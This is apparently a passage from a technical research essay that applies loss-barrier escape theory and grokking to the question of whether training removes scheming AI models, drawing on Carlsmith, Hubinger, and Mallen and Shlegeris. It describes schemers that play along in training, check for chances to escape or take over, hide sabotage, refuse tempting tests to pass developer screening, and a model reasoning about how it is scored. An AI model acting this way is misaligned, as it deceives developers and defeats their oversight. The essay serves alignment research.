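At β = 0.32, the loss has a minimum at w = 0 and another where w³ is about 0.34. The second minimum is higher by about 0.020, so an escape from rank 1 to rank 2 would increase the total loss. Rank 2 has the lower loss only when β is below about 0.29. The caption of the figure that shows the escapes gives β as 0.03 instead. At that value, rank 2 would have the lower loss by 0.28, and the barrier would be only about 0.00002. The runs therefore escaped to the higher minimum if they used β = 0.32, and to the lower one if they used β = 0.03.

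### The size of the fitted barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner estimated an effective barrier of 0.15 from the slope of the line through the escape times, but computed a barrier of only 0.003 from the loss. Solving their equation at β = 0.32 gives a saddle at a feature strength of about 0.09 instead of 0.41, and a barrier of about 0.028. This reduces the discrepancy from a factor of 50 to about five.

They attribute the rest to the curvature in the other directions. But in Kramers' formula, the curvatures affect only the prefactor, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, so they can't make the barrier look higher.

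The constant that converts η/B into a temperature is a more likely cause. The temperature is

T = η/(BC)

and the slope against B/η is C times the barrier. The slope alone can't separate the two. Ersoy and Wiesner estimated C from the trace of the gradient covariance, which adds up the noise in all 170 directions, but they don't report its value. Kramers' formula needs the noise in a single direction. Using the whole trace in its place would overstate the temperature, and therefore the barrier, by up to 170 times if the noise were uniform. Weak noise along the escape route would also raise the apparent barrier, for the physical reason that the climb is then harder than the average noise suggests.

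The R² of 0.991 is also less decisive than it looks, because the escape times are measured in epochs and any slow process takes more epochs at a lower learning rate. If the escape time had grown only in proportion to 1/η, with no barrier involved, a straight line fitted to its logarithm at the same five learning rates would still have had an R² of 0.91. The measured fit is better, but it uses only five points.

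The fitted law also does not explain the original 5,500-epoch wait. The series used learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, while the trapped network trained at 0.08. Even if the exponent was as high as 20 at the lowest rate, it would be only 0.125 at 0.08. An exponent of 20 makes the wait hundreds of millions of times longer than the prefactor, while an exponent of 0.125 makes it 13% longer.

### Grokking as an escape

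*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has learned its training data. Power and colleagues first described it in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. If grokking were an escape from a worse basin, it would be a common case in which training finds a better solution late.

To reproduce the gap between training and test performance, Ersoy and Wiesner started a network at rank 1 and trained it on only 25 samples. The test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But the stated batch size was 64, larger than the training set. Unless the batches contained repeated samples, every batch was the full data set and there was no minibatch noise.

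A long delay can occur here even without noise. This experiment used a weight decay of 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the second feature starts with w = 0.01 in the model above and g stays at exactly 0.8, the feature takes about 1,400 epochs to grow to the strength that counted as an escape in the experiment. The network would then have been moving downhill the whole time, though very slowly at first.

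Other explanations of grokking also don't require the loss to rise. Ersoy and Wiesner list several. Liu and colleagues treat regularization as the main driver. Rubin and colleagues compare grokking to a phase transition with an entropy barrier, but Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier and proposed a slow relaxation like that of glass. Some solvable linear models also show grokking.

Changing the batch size would help to show whether grokking is an escape over a barrier or a slow descent. If it is an escape, the delay should grow exponentially with the batch size at a fixed learning rate. A slow descent should take about the same number of steps at any batch size if the noise is weak. Ersoy and Wiesner propose this kind of test for existing grokking tasks.

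### The time available to a large language model

Modern language models train for far more steps than these toy networks, but their batches are also much larger. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives step counts for two models, one of them a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only part of its weights on each token. Dividing the training tokens by the tokens per batch gives the number of steps for the models in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

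The last column of the table gives, in units of the noise strength D, the highest barrier that a run has a fair chance of crossing under Kramers' formula. It uses the generous limit from earlier, that t/τ₀ is at most about a third of the number of steps.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate | Steps | Highest barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 10.5 trillion | 2.1 million, then 8.4 million | 0.0003 | 3.5 million | 14D |
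| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 10.5 trillion | 4.2 million, then 8.4 million | 0.0004 | 2.0 million | 13D |
| Instella-MoE | 7.1 trillion | 16.8 million | 0.0004 | 423,000 | 12D |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 100.6 million | 0.00026 | 447,000 | 12D |

The longest run has eight times as many steps as the shortest, but this raises the limit only from 12D to 14D, because the wait grows exponentially with the barrier. The limit is lower in flat basins, between 6.5D and 8.6D if the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01. Later stages of training are usually shorter, which also lowers the limit. Instella-MoE's next stage used about 100 billion tokens, or about 24,000 steps, which gives a limit of about 9D.

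Learning-rate schedules change these figures very little. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept its peak learning rate for the first 28 trillion tokens, then cut it to a tenth over the next 12 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token run in which the rate fell only over the last 5 trillion. Even if crossings stop as soon as the rate begins to fall, losing a third of the steps lowers the limit by only 0.4D.

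Converting these limits into actual losses requires the noise strength D, which none of these reports gives. The jitter in the loss provides a rough estimate. When a weight fluctuates at the bottom of a bowl, the noise raises the average loss by D/2, where D is the noise strength in that direction. A barrier of 12D to 14D is therefore 24 to 28 times the extra loss from the escape direction.

Suppose that removing all the noise at the end of a run would lower its loss by 0.05. If the noise were spread evenly over ten directions, the run could have crossed a barrier of up to about 0.12. With a thousand directions the limit would be about 0.001, and with a million it would be about one millionth. Draxler and colleagues found paths between image classifiers along which the loss rose by between 0.004 and 0.25. In this example, a run could cross the lowest of those barriers only if the noise were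 concentrated in about 300 directions or fewer, and the highest only if it were concentrated in five or fewer.

The batch size adds more uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used batches 48 times as large as those in the first phase of LLM-jp-4 8B, with a slightly lower learning rate. Under plain SGD and with the same gradient variance per token, its noise would be 55 times weaker. Under Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, it could be only about eight times weaker, because larger batches make the gradients smaller and the steps relatively longer. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, used a different optimizer, Muon, for most of their weights. Muon makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all its directions, and the escape formulas above don't cover it.

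It is also unclear whether Kramers' formula is the right law for these runs. The formula assumes uniform noise, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls an "idealized assumption". Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, discusses it alongside the power law and the heavy-tailed theory, and notes that nobody has measured which of them holds in language-model pre-training. The power law would change the predicted escape rates little at the losses typical of language models, but heavy tails could change them much more unless gradient clipping prevents long jumps.

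These formulas all assume a fixed loss surface. The mix of training data changed partway through training for both LLM-jp-4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which changed the loss that SGD was minimizing. A barrier may then shrink or disappear, and the run can move to another basin without an unlikely series of gradient errors.

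## Whether training selects against a small computational cost across a barrier

The loss gap δ has so far been an arbitrary small number. In the debate about scheming, it is the extra loss that comes from reasoning about strategy. A schemer has to work out that behaving well in training serves its long-term goals, while a model whose goal is simply to do the task can skip that reasoning. If the two otherwise behave alike, the second model has slightly more computation left for the task and should reach a slightly lower loss.

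### The cost argument

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this argument and describes three kinds of extra reasoning a schemer might need. It has to decide to play along with training, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. Carlsmith expects the decision to take fairly little computation and the checking to be harder, since developers can set traps that look like real opportunities.

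Carlsmith's numerical estimate covers only the decision to scheme. He imagines a 1,000-layer network that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes ten of those steps, it uses roughly 0.1% of the computation. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, so a schemer can also have a goal that takes fewer parameters to store. Carlsmith estimates that this reduces the parameters needed by no more than 0.0001%, and guesses that the extra computation outweighs this advantage. He calls the calculation hazy and notes that it may not apply to models that can plan in parallel with the task or remember an earlier decision.

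The share of computation must be converted into a difference in loss, δ. Suppose, for illustration, that giving up 0.1% of the computation raises the loss as much as training with 0.1% less compute, and that the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A loss of 2 would then rise by 0.0001, so δ = 0.0001 is a reasonable example value.

The strategy could also leave performance unchanged. An ordinary network runs all its layers on every input, so using ten steps for strategy reduces performance only if the task could have used those steps. Carlsmith also warns that training may have too much "slack" to respond to such a small difference, which other factors could outweigh, such as when developers stop the run.

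In another version of the argument, SGD favours fast algorithms even when they get no extra reward. Carlsmith treats this as a separate kind of selection. In escape theory, this bias would have to come from something other than the loss gap, such as curvature or gradient noise. There is no obvious reason why faster algorithms should have flatter minima.

Newer writing keeps the argument that training selects against extra computation but gives it a smaller role. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis partly because it requires no unnecessary planning. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), list speed as one influence alongside simplicity, the number of possible goals, and habits from pre-training.

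### High and low path dependence

Even if SGD would favor the model that needs less computation, training has to be able to reach it. Carlsmith considers the possibility that spaces with so many dimensions always contain a path to it. The order in which a model learns things would then not matter, and SGD would gradually turn a schemer into a model that seeks reward for its own sake, because the schemer is slower. Most discussions of scheming instead assume that a schemer arises fairly early and then keeps training from turning it into another kind of model.

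In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger calls these possibilities low and high *path dependence*. If path dependence is low, similar training runs all converge on essentially the same solution. If it is high, they can end in very different models, depending on the route each one takes. For high path dependence, Hubinger cites the kind of difference between fine-tuned BERT models that Juneja and colleagues studied. He also cites *reinforcement learning*, where identical setups sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. This method scores a model's outputs with a *reward* and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

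Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence included grokking, because the networks all end up with the same algorithm. He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of SGD finding a given solution is similar to the probability that random initial weights produce it, given that they fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought either could be true.

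The answer may differ between training processes, and between a model's loss and its behaviour. Random and deliberate changes can have different effects. If nearly all random starts led to the same kind of model, a carefully chosen early intervention might still produce another kind. Developers could then have a lot of influence on whether a model schemes, even though chance would have little.

Hubinger expects low path dependence to favour schemers, because he thinks SGD is biased more strongly toward algorithms that take little information to specify than toward fast ones. He cites translation networks of different sizes, among which the smallest networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly had the worst test performance. He infers that a strong pressure toward speed would make models uncompetitive. But the experiment varied the number of parameters, and a small network can still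 run a slow algorithm.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their behavioral selection model to Bayesian inference, with starting tendencies as the prior and selection as the evidence. They acknowledge that the model won't help much if path dependence is strong. For example, early penalties might teach an AI to avoid a way of cheating, and it would then never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motivations.

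### Trimming the cost by continuous descent

The argument that training selects against a schemer's extra computation is strongest if there is no barrier. In that case, the schemer is not at a minimum, because some small change to its weights would reduce its strategic reasoning and lower the loss.

A toy model gives a sense of the speed. Let p be the share of inputs on which the model reasons about strategy, and let a single weight z control it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The extra loss is δp, and gradient descent changes z at the rate

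dz/dt = −δp(1 − p)

Reducing p from 50% to 1% takes about 108/δ time units, or about 11 million steps at δ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1. Reducing it further to 0.1% takes about eight times as long as that first reduction, because the gradient weakens as the reasoning becomes rarer. Adam could be much faster, since it rescales small gradients.

If SGD shortens a schemer's reasoning, it might also remove the scheming. Carlsmith points out that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. SGD might then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goals that first led to it. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly suggest in the behavioral selection model that if a schemer never does anything in training except earn reward, its other tendencies may weaken until it seeks reward for its own sake.

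But gradient descent could equally produce a schemer that uses less computation. Once the model has stored the conclusion, the goal behind it takes almost no computation. Hubinger argues that the gradient then has no effect on the goal, because any long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour in training. He makes an exception for regularization, which includes weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient halves about every 23,000 steps, which is fast enough to erase the weight during pre-training. With the same weight decay and a learning rate of one millionth, halving takes about seven million steps. Weight decay also can't erase a weight that the model uses for something else, and a schemer's goals may share most of their weights with its knowledge of the world.

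The result of checking for a chance to escape is harder to store, because it can change from one input to the next. The checks therefore continue to use computation, and descent keeps pushing the model to check less often. A schemer that rarely checks is also less likely to notice a real opportunity. Continuous descent therefore works against schemers, but it acts most strongly on the parts of scheming that use the most computation and may leave the goals in place.

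### A level path to the cheaper model

A low-loss path could also connect the schemer to the model that uses less computation but be nearly flat near the schemer. If the loss fell by a total of 0.0001 along a valley as long as the earlier VGG-16 curve, gradient descent would take about 60 million time units to travel it.

Noise could move the run across the distance sooner, but at D = 0.01 the final odds in favour of the model that uses less computation would be only 1.01 to 1. A 2% difference in curvature in a single direction would shift the odds by the same amount, and a larger rise in curvature along the path could create an entropic barrier. If the two models behave alike on every training example, there may also be very little gradient noise along the path to move the run.

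The number of solutions on each side of the barrier matters more here than the computational cost. Carlsmith illustrates how selection might still overcome a large difference in numbers. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that doesn't lead to scheming, and argues that if each gradient step can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps are enough to pick out a non-schemer.

That works if every step makes progress, as in continuous descent, but not if the run diffuses among solutions under uniform noise. In that case, the long-run advantage from the loss gap δ is e^(δ/D), however many steps the run takes. If each goal corresponds to an equally wide minimum, the gap has to be at least 69D to outweigh a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. At D = 0.01, that is about 0.69, thousands of times the example cost.

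Carlsmith made up the ratio, and he doubts that SGD chooses among individual models as if all were equally likely. He compares the problem to guessing where someone went for dinner. If the person prefers Mexican food, having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is only weak evidence that they ate Chinese. So if the path is level, schemers' extra computation gives non-schemers only a negligible advantage, and the outcome depends on the curvature and number of solutions of each kind, which nobody knows.

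### A barrier between the two models

No one has published a measurement of a barrier between a schemer and a non-schemer that behave alike, so its height is unknown, and it may not exist.

A barrier could arise from the time horizon of a model's goals. Suppose small changes to the weights gradually shorten a schemer's horizon. Once its goals no longer extend past the end of training, it loses its strategic reason to perform well. If doing the task well is not yet one of its goals, its performance drops, and the gradient lengthens its horizon again. The non-schemer on the far side of the barrier may have a lower loss, but every small step toward it raises the loss.

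For a barrier of 0.01, 100 times the example cost, and a run with t/τ₀ = 10⁶, the ceiling given earlier on the odds is about 1.15. The outcome would depend almost entirely on which kind of model training produced first.

Hubinger expects schemers to come first if training is path-dependent and its objective is complex. Early in training, a model learns *proxies*, rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, an agent that always finds a gold coin at the right edge of the screen may learn to head right. As the model learns more about the world, its understanding of what training rewards may become more accurate than its proxies. Training can correct the proxies one at a time, which takes many changes, each with a diminishing return. Or it can turn them into long-term goals, and the model will then infer that it should do whatever training rewards. Hubinger considers the second route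 much shorter.

Carlsmith doubts that SGD can easily turn a model into a schemer. Gradient descent makes small changes, and each has to improve performance on its own. Extending a goal slightly beyond the current task may bring none of the benefits of full scheming. Earlier training has also pushed the model toward the intended goal, so a small correction in that direction might be easier than creating a new long-term goal.

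His objection about small steps also applies in reverse. If there is no gradual route from an ordinary model to a schemer, there may be no gradual route back, in which case a schemer that arose some other way would be hard to remove.

A high barrier therefore favours whichever kind of model training reaches first. It keeps training from replacing a schemer with a non-schemer that uses less computation, and also from replacing a non-schemer with a schemer, even if schemers have simpler goals or outnumber the alternatives. Hubinger describes both outcomes as stable equilibria.

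### Rival circuits in one network

A network can contain the beginnings of both solutions at once, so picturing them as two separate basins may be misleading. Asked how one set of motives could replace another, Hubinger described a new circuit that gradually comes to determine the model's actions while the old proxies disappear. A circuit that needs less computation might replace a scheming one in the same way.

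In a simple model, the scheming circuit contributes a to the correct output and its rival contributes b, with loss

½(1 − a − b)² + δa

The loss falls evenly along the line from a = 1, b = 0 to a = 0, b = 1, so there is no barrier. Gradient descent covers the distance in 2/δ time units. At δ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, this takes 200,000 steps, which is well within the length of a pre-training run.

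This result depends on how the network builds its circuits. Suppose each circuit's strength is the product of n weights of equal size, and weight decay adds β/2 times the square of each weight to the loss. If the rival supplies a share s of the output, the penalty is

(nβ/2) · [(1 − s)^(2/n) + s^(2/n)]

With n = 1, the penalty is lowest when the circuits each produce half the output. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the scheming circuit would still produce 49.5% of the output, because sharing reduces the penalty by more than the computational cost of scheming. With n = 2, the penalty is the same for every split, so the computational cost can slowly eliminate the scheming circuit.

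With n = 3, the penalty is highest near an equal split, forming a barrier of about 0.39β. At β = 0.01, this barrier is nearly 40 times the computational cost, and the odds are at most about 1.4 for t/τ₀ = 10⁶. A rival whose three weights all start at zero also has no gradient and no gradient noise. Deep linear networks that have to learn a second feature face the same obstacle.

Competition between circuits within one network can therefore avoid a barrier, but deeper circuits may reintroduce it unless the rival circuit is already strong. The rival might well be strong, because a schemer needs nearly all the skills of a non-schemer, and the two may differ mainly in what activates those skills.

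Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty. In Mallen and Shlegeris's simple description, an action that earns a high reward strengthens every pattern in the network that contributed to it. If a scheming circuit and an honest one contribute to the same action, the reward strengthens both, so training can distinguish them only by the small amount of extra reasoning that scheming requires.

### Changing the loss in a later stage

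A new stage of training can remove a barrier, just as a change in the data mix can. Language models first learn to predict text, then usually go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and each stage has its own loss. Hubinger guesses that text prediction alone won't produce schemers because its objective is so simple, but he is less confident about the later stages.

Suppose the barrier has the shape of a sine wave and the new stage adds an even slope toward the other solution. The barrier disappears once this slope lowers the other solution's loss, relative to the current one's, by about three times the barrier's height. A barrier of 0.01 would require a difference of about 0.03, or 300 times the example cost. A stage that only repeats the earlier difference in computational cost won't produce a difference that large, but new tasks could if the two solutions perform differently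 on them.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supports the idea that a change in training matters more than additional time. The experiment used small networks that grok and measured how evenly a learned circuit was spread out, with values near 1 meaning widely distributed. Under the ordinary learning rule, the measure settled by about 40,000 epochs and was 0.605 after 200,000, ten times the original length of training. Under a rule that equalized credit, it ended at 0.990. When networks trained for 20,000 epochs under one rule and then 30,000 under the other, their circuits reorganized, whichever rule came first. This did not happen in networks that kept the same rule throughout.

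The experiment used only three seeds and changed the learning rule rather than the loss. The two circuits distribute the computation differently, but the experiment didn't compare how much computation each one uses. It shows that a solution can persist through long training and still be replaced when the training changes, but not that training replaces a strategy with an equivalent one that uses less computation.

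A new training stage aimed at scheming could also fail to remove it. If developers catch a model misbehaving and train it on that example, Hubinger expects the model to become more cautious, because waiting for a surer opportunity is a much smaller change than acquiring new goals. Training can then lower the loss within the schemer's own basin, without crossing the barrier, even though the extra caution may make scheming take slightly more computation.

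Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so the extra computation that scheming takes is easier to see, and developers can penalize long reasoning. But *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) predicts, with 75% confidence, that a mild length penalty would not remove scheming from a model that already began its reasoning by scheming. The prediction is for a proposed experiment and assumes about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received.

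The post's reasons are slack and poor exploration. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sample contains the scheming passage, comparing them can't show that leaving it out would be better. A model that omits the passage once in a billion samples has a 1% chance of omitting it at least once in ten million samples. Poor exploration can therefore keep a run stuck even if no barrier in the loss separates the two behaviours.

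### Comparing separate runs

Developers can train several models and keep the best, which lets them choose between basins without any run crossing a barrier. Mallen and Shlegeris argue in the behavioral selection model that earlier discussions paid too little attention to this kind of selection.

A developer is unlikely to detect a schemer's extra computation from the loss alone. Suppose final losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a schemer's loss is on average 0.0001 higher than a non-schemer's. A developer who compares one run of each and keeps the one with the lower loss would choose the non-schemer about 53% of the time.

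Behavioural tests could reveal much larger differences, but they don't always disadvantage schemers. If a test offers a high reward for doing something harmful, a model that cares only about reward will accept and expose itself, while a schemer that wants to reach deployment has reason to refuse. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore warn that developer testing can select for competent schemers if it removes other misaligned models and can't identify the competent ones. Schemers can make mistakes, however, especially if they can't reliably distinguish a test from a real opportunity.

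Developers can also increase δ deliberately. Carlsmith suggests giving models less time and computation, making them plan in readable text, and designing traps that take more thought to recognize. These measures would raise δ in every run and would be most useful before a model has settled into either kind of solution.

### Whether cheap solutions come first

If early training favoured solutions that need little computation, barriers would mostly keep non-schemers from becoming schemers. There is some reason to expect this, because a simple habit that helps with a task lowers the loss by itself, while scheming needs a long-term goal, knowledge of the training process and a plan that connects them. Mallen and Shlegeris note in the behavioral selection model that habits suited to particular situations are faster than either scheming or general reward-seeking.

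An algorithm that needs little computation to run can be slow to learn. A table of memorized answers is fast, but a network has to learn every entry separately. General planning takes more computation on each input but can work across many tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to favour general motives, because the model keeps encountering situations that its habits don't cover. Hubinger's case for expecting schemers rests on the same difference, since he considers them slower to run but quicker for training to reach.

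The best evidence about the starting point comes from reasoning models trained from human text. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that their written reasoning showed no traces of scheming in ordinary training environments, even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless. The post attributes this mainly to pre-training, since people working hard on mathematics problems are rarely scheming as they do so, and to the small amount of information that reinforcement learning adds. Partly for these reasons, the post's estimate of the probability of scheming in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold fell from about 25% to about 15%.

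A reply to the post describes an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about how its answers would be scored, and did so more as reinforcement learning continued. Seeking reward differs from scheming, and the post's author responded that the examples came from environments designed to tempt models into breaking rules. But the example still shows that later training can greatly change how a model reasons after pre-training.
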